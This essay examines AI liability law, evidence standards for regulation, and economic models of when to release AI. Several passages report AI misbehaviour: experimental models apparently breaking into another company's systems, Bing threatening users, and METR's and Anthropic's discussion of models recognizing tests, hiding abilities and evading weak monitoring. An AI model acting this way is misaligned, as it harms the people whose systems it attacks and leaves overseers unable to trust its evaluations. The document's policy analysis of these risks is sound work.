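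Flexible law can still leave gaps. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, favors developing negligence law step by step, but thinks courts would have to extend it in at least two ways. They should compensate some economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. They should also adopt a "malfunction doctrine" like the one in product liability, which lets a victim rely on a product's plain malfunction without identifying the exact defect. That would help with AI because even the developer may not know why a model did something.

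Some critics of relying on lawsuits also worry about overregulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that liability is useful where people deploy AI, but finds it ill-suited to frontier development because judges and juries with no particular expertise would write the first real standards while the United States is competing with China. The objection that legislators know too little to write early rules should therefore apply to jurors as well.

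### How the prospect of damages deters

Liability applies after harm occurs, but its defenders expect it to change what developers do beforehand. According to an article in Lawfare, the reasoning behind American product liability law is that a manufacturer that expects to pay for injuries will test its product and add every precaution that costs less than the damage it prevents. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of causing a $10 million accident, and a $300,000 guard would halve that chance. The guard would save the manufacturer $500,000 in expected damages, so the manufacturer would install it even if no regulator knew about the machine.

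Strict liability, unlike negligence law, makes the manufacturer pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. This is easier on victims when nobody outside the company can tell what went wrong.

In a 1984 paper, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the Harvard economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works better than regulation when companies understand their risks better than regulators do. It also saves administrative costs, because courts get involved only after harm occurs. Regulation has the advantage when companies couldn't pay for the harm they cause or would probably escape a lawsuit.

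Frontier AI is a mixed case by these criteria. Developers know far more about their models than any government does, which favors liability. But victims may struggle to prove which model or company hurt them. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues against building AI that people can't control, adds that lawsuits take years and often end in fines too small to matter to these companies. It recommends making executives personally liable, as well as their companies.

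### The judgment-proof problem

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) is Shavell's full analysis of companies that could not pay the damages a court might award. Such "judgment-proof" companies have too little reason to be careful, because they can't lose more than they have.

If a developer worth $50 billion releases a model that causes $500 billion of damage, bankruptcy limits its loss to $50 billion, a tenth of the total. If the chance of such an accident is 1% a year, a precaution that halves it prevents an average of $2.5 billion of damage a year (0.5% of $500 billion) but saves the developer only $250 million (0.5% of $50 billion). If the precaution costs $1 billion a year, a developer that cares only about money will skip it.

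Negligence law does slightly better here than strict liability. If a court would count skipping the precaution as negligence, taking it frees the developer from all liability rather than half. The saving rises to $500 million a year, which is still too little to justify the precaution. But if the precaution cost $400 million, the developer would take it under negligence law but not under strict liability.

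The $50 billion figure is probably too high, because much of an AI company's value comes from expected future profits, and a catastrophe would wipe out many of them. The problem is smaller for a developer like Google, whose parent company is worth trillions. Liability would fail completely if humans went extinct, because nobody could sue.

Defenders of waiting can reply that companies have reasons besides lawsuits to avoid harm. Howell notes that developers tested their models before any law required it, because releasing a harmful model is against their own interest. Their staff would also suffer in a large enough disaster. These motives are real, but a 2025 post on Oxford Law Blogs argues that frontier developers underinvest in safety, partly because they are racing each other and partly because they are judgment-proof, meaning they couldn't pay the full damages they might owe.

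That post proposes making all frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage beyond what the responsible company can pay. The proposal is modeled on the state funds that cover an insurance company's customers when the company fails. A Lawfare article on the same proposal explains that joint liability would give developers a reason to monitor one another. In the example, though, covering the damage would take ten companies worth $50 billion each, and paying would bankrupt the careful ones along with the careless one.

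An essay in the magazine Noema suggests using punitive damages, which courts add to compensation as punishment. When an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the company would pay for the risk it took as well as the harm it did. If 100 such accidents, each causing $10 million in harm, occur for every $500 billion catastrophe, a court could add $5 billion to the damages for each accident. A company worth $50 billion could pay that, so the threat would deter it. But the court would have to estimate how close each accident came to disaster. The punitive award would also be 500 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional.

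### Compulsory insurance and strict liability

A government could also require developers to carry insurance, which would add to the money victims can recover. Insurance also gives a developer a financial reason to be careful, but only if the insurer can check the developer's precautions and charge less for better ones.

The table applies this to the same developer and the same $1 billion precaution. It assumes insurers charge exactly the average loss they expect to cover.

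| Arrangement | Yearly saving from the precaution | Does the developer take it? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no insurance | $0.25 billion | No |
| Negligence, no insurance | $0.5 billion | No |
| Strict liability, $100 billion of insurance | $0.75 billion | No |
| Strict liability, $450 billion of insurance | $2.5 billion | Yes |

The developer would need more than $150 billion of insurance for the precaution to pay for itself, and probably no one would sell that much. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that insurers are adding exclusions to their policies as losses from AI grow.

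*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) applies the precedent of nuclear power to AI disasters that are very large but still insurable. American reactor operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, and the law caps what they owe. The insurance and the pool together provide about $16 billion, or roughly 3% of the damage in the example. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes raising more money through catastrophe bonds, which already cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors earn attractive returns on these bonds but lose money if the disaster happens. Pricing them for AI would require an estimate of the odds of a disaster, and experts' estimates differ widely.

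The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wants states to adopt strict liability for catastrophic harm. Its model bill (Future of Life Institute, 2026) would let victims recover damages without proving negligence or a defect. According to the bill's findings, developers routinely use contracts to pass liability to businesses that build on their models, although those businesses can do little to test them. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026) supports the proposal by arguing that a single failure could do more damage than any victim or insurer could absorb. That is a good reason to put the cost on developers, but a developer worth less than the damage couldn't absorb it either.

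Strict liability can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could greatly raise what they pay to insure against injury. They would be worse off if the extra safety were worth less than the extra cost.

*Product Safety in the Age of AI* (Chen and Hua, 2024) examines how liability rules could work for products that act partly on their own, such as self-driving cars. These products can cause ordinary accidents as well as rare, large-scale harm for which full liability is impractical. Charging companies more than the actual damage for ordinary accidents can discourage them from giving products too much autonomy, and can benefit society even if it reduces research. When research reduces a product's risks in general, a well-designed liability rule can lead companies to choose the right amount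 of both autonomy and research.

It can't do so when the research is aimed at the extreme risk, probably because avoiding lawsuits over ordinary accidents gives a company little reason to study a disaster it could never pay for. Chen and Hua add, in the version published in *The Economic Journal* in 2026, that regulation limiting the extreme risk can perform better than liability. So even in a model where courts have considerable freedom to set damages, the case for relying on them is weakest for the harms that matter most in this debate.

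### California's suit and the federal investigation

California's suit against OpenAI tests how far existing law reaches. OpenAI announced the break-in on July 21, 2026, and Attorney General Rob Bonta sued 118 days later. Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* that Bonta's office had said two months before suing that it was investigating.

The suit relies on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which mentions AI. A public nuisance is something that interferes unreasonably with rights the whole community shares, such as a factory that fouls a town's air. Bonta argues that OpenAI endangered the public by testing models without adequate safeguards when it knew they were dangerous, and that it misled people about its precautions. He wants civil penalties, a court order changing the company's practices and the surrender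 of any profits from those practices.

If the suit succeeds, existing law will have applied more broadly than many supporters of new rules expect. The agents were running on experimental models that OpenAI had not released. The state is also trying to prevent future harm, which an ordinary claim for compensation would not do.

The suit also shows the limits of this approach. The claim that OpenAI misled the public depends on what it had promised, so a developer that promised less would be harder to sue on that ground. Bonta also complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI replies that it has published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. If OpenAI is right about the other labs, that supports a rule covering all of them, since an order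 against OpenAI would bind only OpenAI.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. It had subpoenaed both companies by mid-October (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026), about 12 weeks after OpenAI announced the break-in. On October 26 it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). The commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and under federal law a practice can be unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury, even if it hasn't yet. But this power was designed for dealings between businesses and consumers, so it fits poorly when an unreleased model attacks another company.

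Neither case had produced a ruling by early December. Contested cases like these can take years, while developers release new models every few months. Developers also face regulatory costs under existing law. Anthropic has warned investors that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models, and no statute specified those changes in advance.

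## How much evidence a rule should need

The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic depend on evidence about past events. Lawmakers who want a rule in place before such events happen have less evidence. They can restrict a harmless model, which is a false alarm, or fail to restrict a dangerous one, which is a miss.

### False alarms and missed dangers

An evidence standard sets how sure a regulator must be before it acts. A higher standard prevents some false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous models.

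Suppose a regulator reviews 1,000 harmless models and 10 dangerous ones over several years. Under a loose standard, it restricts any model with one worrying test result, and so restricts 9 of the dangerous models and 100 harmless ones. Under a strict standard, it waits for a second laboratory to reproduce the result, and so restricts 6 of the dangerous models and 10 harmless ones.

The loose standard produces 90 more false alarms and 3 fewer misses, so it is better whenever a miss costs more than 30 times as much as a false alarm. If the restriction is a one-month delay that costs $1 billion in lost benefits, the loose standard is worth using for dangers that would cause more than $30 billion in damage. That threshold rises to $1.8 trillion for a five-year ban costing $60 billion, and falls to $30 million if the regulator only asks for a report that costs $1 million to write.

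Expensive AI rules need more evidence than cheap ones, so no single standard of evidence fits all of them. Raising or lowering the standard can't reduce both kinds of mistake at once, so a regulator who wants to reduce both needs a better test.

### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also calls the timing problem an "evidence dilemma". AI models improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to interpret. One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* recounts that in the second edition, published on February 3, 2026, more than 100 experts set out the risks of acting early and of waiting but did not say which is worse. According to Inside Privacy, the report makes no specific policy recommendations.

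The dilemma is worse for AI than for most products because the evidence goes out of date sooner. A three-year drug trial still describes the drug that patients will take, whereas a developer would probably replace an AI model several times during a study of that length. Demanding more evidence can therefore delay a rule until few people still use the model that was studied.

### SB 1047, the veto and SB 53

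California's legislators had to choose a standard in 2024, when they considered SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut a model down. They would also have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

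Much of the opposition concerned evidence. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, writing that California's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He doubted that a model's size was a good guide to its danger, and objected that the bill held large models to stringent standards even for basic functions, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

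In the same message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before regulating. He was asking for more evidence than the bill's supporters had but less than a disaster would provide, and he didn't say how much would be enough.

He left the question to a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report that June, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). It took no position on any bill, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defined "evidence" much more broadly than Lofgren's letter had, to include predictions, simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing (red-teaming).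 The report noted that policymakers can often insist on randomized trials in medicine. The science of testing AI is too immature for that, so a government that accepts only observed harm ignores most of the available evidence.

The group also found that companies disclosed too little about the data they train on, their safety practices, their testing before release and what happens afterward. It called its approach "trust but verify" and recommended policies that generate evidence: public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers, legal protection for outside researchers who test models, and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

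Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around these recommendations in July 2025, and Newsom signed it that September, a year after the veto. The law requires disclosure and incident reporting, and it protects whistleblowers. It does not ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk or require audits. It also requires an annual review of its definitions, following the group's warning that any threshold would need updating.

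SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. It requires them to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any. Some of the duties it leaves out had support within the industry. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

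Amodei's reply also bears on Lofgren's complaint. He says that Anthropic has seen concerning results in trials of whether its models help people with dangerous biology, and that it has blocked possible attempts to use them for biological weapons. This is the kind of evidence opponents said was missing in 2024, and Anthropic collected it itself. It is not evidence of mass casualties, and it doesn't show that SB 1047 was the right bill.

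### The case against a high standard

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, cite Newsom's veto and Lofgren's letter among several calls to wait for better evidence. They think such calls can be self-defeating. If a government waits for evidence of harm before requiring disclosure, it may never get that evidence, because the companies hold it.

They also expect the available evidence to make AI look safer than it is. Companies choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers study what they can measure, so they know more about a model's openly offensive statements than about its subtler biases. Safety records can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the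 tenth. And much of the research comes from the companies that a law would regulate, or from academics they have funded.

Casper and colleagues draw on the history of tobacco and fossil fuels. They quote three statements with the subject removed and ask readers to guess which are about AI. One is from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". Another is from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer, a physicist who opposed action on climate change. The third is from Lofgren's letter. The statements are hard to tell apart, and delay protected the tobacco and fossil fuel industries for decades.

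Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers may do with their models, from "process" regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food regulation, for example, banning an ingredient is substantive and requiring a nutrition label is process. They argue that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but that it is a reason to introduce process regulation sooner.

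They list 15 goals of the second kind. A government would set up an AI institute and make developers register their most powerful models, including those they never release. Developers would document each model's intended behavior, the risks that they and independent assessors see, and their plans for reducing those risks. They would also document security, computing power, shutdown procedures and what happens after release. The authorities would see the full documents, and the public would see a redacted version. Courts could compare a developer's documents with those of its peers. The remaining goals are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and prompt incident reports.

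Companies have an incentive not to write dangers down, which is the reason for so much documentation. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning businesses that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later help a plaintiff. At a company that follows this advice, engineers who are worried about a danger may write less about it, leaving less evidence in the company's files.

Most governments were a long way from these goals when Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025:

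| Jurisdiction | Goals met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Brazil (proposals only) | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| United States | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 14 |

The scores treat all 15 goals as equal, though some clearly matter more than others, and count some measures that were only proposals, including both American measures scored as partial. The United States would also score higher now that California, New York and Illinois have their own laws. Still, no jurisdiction fully required independent risk assessments, and none let courts compare developers' documents. Those two gaps matter because meeting these goals would do the most to stop companies from filing empty paperwork.

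### Whether AI resembles tobacco

An obvious weakness of the comparison with tobacco is that the evidence already existed in 1965. The US Surgeon General had concluded a year earlier that smoking caused lung cancer in men, and the cigarette companies' own researchers had found plenty of cause for concern. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had spent decades deceiving the public about the dangers. Similarly, scientists at the oil company Exxon made fairly accurate projections of global warming from the late 1970s, while the company stressed the uncertainty in public.

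So when those industries called for more evidence, they were asking people to disregard evidence that already existed. When Lofgren made a similar call in 2024, nobody had shown that a model had caused mass casualties, and no one has found proof of it hidden in a company's files. A demand for evidence can be right in one case and a way of stalling in another, so the quotations show only that such demands are easy to abuse.

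AI executives have also behaved differently from tobacco executives. No cigarette company asked the government to slow cigarette sales, but Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that a number of researchers and industry leaders now think the risk of losing control of AI is urgent enough to justify slowing its development.

The tobacco analogy holds up better on who controls the evidence. Outsiders had no independent way to count the losses of control that California alleges in its suit against OpenAI. A company that controls the evidence might hide a danger to avoid regulation, or exaggerate one to win rules that its smaller rivals can't afford. A regulator that can't see the evidence can't tell which is happening, which is a reason for disclosure even if the tobacco comparison is unfair.

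### What outside evidence of safety looks like

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tried to check one company's private evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the risks from its models as of July 15. One part argues that the risk from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, is low. The report divides this argument into eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong abilities hidden from testers and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely to have escaped notice. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, for example that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and so behave better in them than elsewhere.

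In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on October 20. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

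A defender of waiting can fairly point out that the outsiders agreed with the company. How reassuring that is depends on how likely the same methods were to catch a dangerous model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that an assessment clears 90% of safe models. If it also clears 60% of dangerous ones, a clean result only lowers the chance of danger from 10% to about 7%. If it clears just 5% of dangerous ones, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.6%. These figures are invented, but METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods suggest that the real case is uncomfortably close to the first.

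METR's main reason for agreeing, the models' limited ability, also won't last. It is a good argument about the models of July 2026, but it gets weaker with each new model. If safeguards don't improve at least as quickly as the models do, the same review could lead to the opposite conclusion within a few releases.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have redacted their review or stopped them from publishing it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR's conclusions did not change while the company was checking the review.

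Two weeks later METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was based on far more access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. That is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one, since publishing a faster way to build AI would speed everyone up. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

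METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how slowly evidence can reach the public. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for models that automate AI research. The public learned this on November 5, 113 days after the date the assessment covered.

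Outside review can still improve what a company publishes. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, and said it expected the company to revise the public version. But METR reviewed these reports because Anthropic allowed it to, and a less cooperative developer could have refused.

Better access alone won't fix this. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough for an outsider to confirm or refute. Even when a model does well on a test of alignment, it's hard to tell whether its training made it safer or just taught it to pass. An auditor can check a company's accounts because accountants have agreed on what counts as profit. AI evaluators have no such agreement yet, so if a law required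 developers to "prove" safety today, neither the developers nor METR could do it.

### Evidence first, and the danger of stopping there

The first rules should probably produce evidence. Casper and colleagues and the California working group both reached this position in 2025, from different starting points. Five members of the California group, including Li and its lead writer Rishi Bommasani, had earlier signed an article that Casper and colleagues criticized because it set a high standard of evidence without making clear what would meet it. The disagreement was narrower than it looked, because the article applied that standard only to "highly committal" policy.

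Defenders of waiting have the same reason to accept such rules as to support incident reporting, but developers might object to the cost. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to take the most burdensome steps on the list, such as risk assessments. They call the risk of some unnecessary paperwork practically negligible, which is reasonable for registering a model but less so for an independent assessment. If a developer can't release its model until the assessor finishes, a process rule has the same effect as a temporary ban and should need more evidence than a registration requirement.

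Another objection is that disclosure will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues accept that it might, but only if the information persuades lawmakers that stricter rules are needed. It would be odd to keep information from voters to prevent a decision the industry dislikes.

A more serious worry is that lawmakers will stop at requiring disclosure. A developer that must publish its safety practices and follow them has a reason to promise less. According to Mowshowitz, the safety advocate Nathan Calvin makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, saying it was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, with nothing binding on its internal use of models. Amodei defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. He may be right, but a rule that allows this much flexibility does little to protect the public.

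Nutrition labels work partly because shoppers who dislike what they read can buy something else. Hugging Face had no such choice in July 2026, because it was not a customer for the models that broke into its systems. Even a thorough published report on those models would have helped Hugging Face only if someone with the power to restrict them had read it and acted.

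## What economic models say about waiting and learning

A regulator that can restrict an AI model still has to decide when to do so. Better evidence may arrive later, but holding a model back deprives the public of its benefits in the meantime, and a release may be impossible to undo. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, first for wilderness and highways and more recently for AI. Some conclude that society should adopt AI slowly, and others that it should adopt it quickly. They disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about how people find out that a technology is harmful and whether anyone can then withdraw it.

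### The value of keeping a choice open

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines the decision whether to develop an area of wilderness. A government that preserves the land this year can still develop it next year, but it can't restore the wilderness after building on it. If people will know more by next year about what the wilderness is worth, preserving it now has extra value, because the government can still act on what it learns. Economists call this option value (strictly, "quasi-option value"). The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

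Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result in the same year, using the example of a planned highway around Paris that would destroy public forests. A planner who replaces each uncertain value with its average will approve irreversible projects too often, even if the planner is indifferent to risk. The argument therefore doesn't need to give extra weight to the worst outcome, as maximin does. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that this effect holds if information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility, but fails if people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another.

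Both sides of the timing debate can appeal to option value. Safety campaigners want to delay a model's release until people know more about it, while people who favor regulating later want to delay the rule. The OECD notes that a policy's costs can also be irreversible, as when money is spent on equipment with only one use. A one-month hold would be easier to undo than a ban that led a developer to close a laboratory and lose its staff. Option value favors delaying whichever step is harder to reverse, which for a downloadable model is usually the release.

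Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher's result assumes information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. A government can study a forest without cutting it down, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is any oil. People can learn about some of AI's effects from laboratory tests while they wait to deploy it, but other effects become clear only through use.

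### A two-period example

In a hypothetical example, a new AI model has a 10% chance of being harmful. In each of two periods, full use of the model brings a gain of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 100 if it is harmful. Waiting for one period reveals whether the model is harmful, and so does using it for one period.

Full use loses 1 per period on average, because a 90% chance of gaining 10 adds 9 and a 10% chance of losing 100 subtracts 10. An irreversible release therefore loses an average of 2 over the two periods, which is worse than never releasing the model. But a regulator that waits one period, and then releases the model only if it is safe, has a 90% chance of gaining 10. That plan gains 9 on average, compared with 0 for the best plan that ignores learning, and the difference is the option value of waiting.

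If the regulator can withdraw the model, releasing it immediately scores 8, because the public bears the average loss of 1 for only one period. Starting with a trial on a tenth of users cuts that loss to 0.1 and raises the score to 8.9.

| Plan | Waiting and use both teach | Only use teaches | Both teach, but one copy can do the full damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible release now | −2 | −2 | −2 |
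| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversible release now | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Trial on a tenth of users | 8.9 | 8.9 | −0.1 |
| Wait one period, then decide | 9 | 0 | 9 |

If a regulator can learn about an AI model only from its use, waiting leaves it knowing no more in the second period than in the first. It still can't justify a release, so waiting scores 0 and the trial becomes the best plan.

The trial works because the damage shrinks with the number of users. That assumption is reasonable for a model that gives bad medical advice, but not for one that could help a single user release a pathogen. If one copy can do the full damage, a harmful model still does damage of 100 during the trial, while a safe one brings only a tenth of the benefit, so the trial scores −0.1. An immediate full release still scores 8, because it does no more damage than the trial and benefits ten times as many people. That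 score assumes that the damage stops when the regulator withdraws the model. If it doesn't stop, and the regulator learns nothing by waiting, the best choice is never to release the model.

The example illustrates Henry's point if the chance of harm is 6% instead of 10%. An irreversible release would then gain 6.8 on average, and a planner who looked only at the average would approve it, even though waiting would gain 9.4. Releasing the model irreversibly without waiting is better only if the chance of harm is below about 4.8%.

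### When time brings the answers

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) assumes that people learn by waiting. It models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, after which it does damage in every sector that uses it, in proportion to its capability, and some of those sectors can't switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely that one is coming.

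A sector should switch when

*extra output now > μ × λ × η × cost of being stuck*

where μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming at all, λ is the yearly chance of it happening if so, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% and η is 50%. After 20 quiet years μ has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. As it falls, more sectors should switch, starting with the least dangerous. Adoption is slow at first and speeds up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

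In the illustration, the old technology grows 2% a year and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows 2.6% a year, every sector should be using it after about 40 years. If it grows 3.8% a year, that takes almost 60 years. By the same formula, about 78% of sectors should have switched after 40 years with the slower growth, but only about 30% with the faster growth.

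Faster growth in a technology's capability can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. The damage grows along with the capability, so being stuck with a fast-growing technology does more harm. Also, when a technology promises enormous gains far into the future, a short delay gives up only a small part of them. In the early years, though, faster growth can still speed up adoption.

Companies that bear only part of the damage from a technology will adopt it too quickly, and the most dangerous sectors may be among the first to do so. AI-generated disinformation, for instance, might be profitable for a social media platform but disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can do better than no regulation by banning the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leaving the others free to use it.

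The 40 and 60 years are not forecasts, because nobody knows the right values for μ, λ or the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that faster adoption could be best if rules or other factors prevented misuse. Their result also depends heavily on the assumption that people learn just as quickly when no sector uses the technology as when all of them do. That is plausible for a flaw that researchers can find in a laboratory, but much less so for the effects of AI on schools or elections.

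### When only use brings the answers

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption. The model again has two periods, and the chance that a harmful technology is found to be harmful in the first equals the share of people using it. If everyone uses it, people learn for certain whether it is harmful. The chance of discovering a harm is one in ten if a tenth of people use the technology, and there is no chance if nobody uses it.

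If adoption is reversible, the regulator should release the technology to everyone immediately or not at all. Even a regulator that expects a loss in the first period may prefer a full release, because it can then withdraw the technology if it proves harmful and keep it if it proves safe. In the two-period example, a full reversible release is worthwhile up to a 16.7% chance of harm, compared with 9.1% without learning.

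Under Gans's assumption, a small trial on a tenth of users would score −0.1 instead of the 8.9 in the table. It would miss a harmful model nine times out of ten, so a clean result would only lower the chance of harm from 10% to about 9.1%.

When adoption is irreversible, the right speed depends on how optimistic the regulator is at the start. An optimistic regulator, who would otherwise release the technology to everyone, may have reason to slow down. A mildly pessimistic one, who would otherwise block it, should allow some adoption to learn more. In the example, with a 10% chance of harm, the best plan is an irreversible release to 45% of users, which scores about 1. The drawback of learning this way is that those users are stuck with the model if it turns out to be harmful.

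Gans calls the alternative "lab learning" and compares it to the testing of drugs and building designs. Lab tests are good at finding direct effects but less good at finding those that depend on how people respond. For example, generative AI might demotivate students at first but later give them new, more personal ways to learn, so a short test that caught only the first effect could delay something useful.

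The case for hurrying disappears if laboratory tests can reveal the same dangers as real use, and it weakens if small trials reveal more than Gans assumes, as they often do. A trial with 10,000 users will almost certainly reveal a flaw that affects one user in a hundred, even if the product will eventually have 100 million users. But finding a danger that appears once in a billion conversations might take something close to a full release.

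### A trial, then a decision

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model a developer that chooses how many people get its algorithm in the first period and then decides whether to release it to everyone. They assume that the first few users in a trial add more information than later ones, and that beyond a certain number, extra users add none. In their two-period example, that number is a tenth of all users.

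The developer collects the revenue but bears little of the harm to other people, and it expects less of that harm than the regulator does. Without regulation, it runs trials that are too large or skips them, and it releases some algorithms that the regulator would withdraw.

The usual remedy in economics is a Pigouvian tax, which charges a company for the harm it does to others. A tax on actual damage, which resembles strict liability, works if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk. If they disagree, it can fail even when the developer could pay in full. Suppose a release would earn the developer $1 billion and an accident would cost $20 billion. A regulator that puts the chance of an accident at 10% expects $2 billion of damage and would block the release. A developer that puts the chance at 2% expects to pay only $400 million, so it goes ahead. This weakness of liability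 is separate from the judgment-proof problem and would remain even if every developer were fully insured at a price based on the developer's own estimate of the risk.

The regulator could instead charge for expected damage in advance, using its own estimate. That works for the final release but not for the trial. An optimistic developer expects good results, so it wants a larger trial than a pessimistic one, and a single tax rate per user can't lead both to choose the right size. The regulator could set a separate rate for each developer if it knew what each one believed, but developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

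Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator limit the number of users in the trial and then, depending on the results, approve a full release or order the developer to withdraw the algorithm. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. A tax could achieve the same thing if it rose sharply at the limit, for example by taking all the revenue of a developer that exceeded it, but such a tax would in effect be a limit. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos as a trial of this kind, although no regulator required it.

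Guerreiro and colleagues think damage payments work well if developers know much more than regulators and broadly agree with them about the risks. They also find that a trial is useless when a release is irreversible, so the regulator should simply permit or forbid the algorithm. Gans finds some value in a partial release even then, because in Gans's model the regulator can't take the technology away from its first users but can still keep it from everyone else. Guerreiro and colleagues instead assume that learning no longer matters after an irreversible release.

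A more basic limitation is that these models use the regulator's beliefs to evaluate every outcome. If the developer is right about the risk and the regulator is too pessimistic, the supposedly optimal limit keeps a good product from people who would benefit from it.

### A speed limit that moves

In practice, regulators learn both from the passage of time and from a technology's use. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning. In their model, a developer scales a technology up over time and can't scale it back down. The developer knows at least as much as the regulator, and the regulator can't predict what else the developer will learn. The developer also has more to gain from success than society does, or less to lose from failure.

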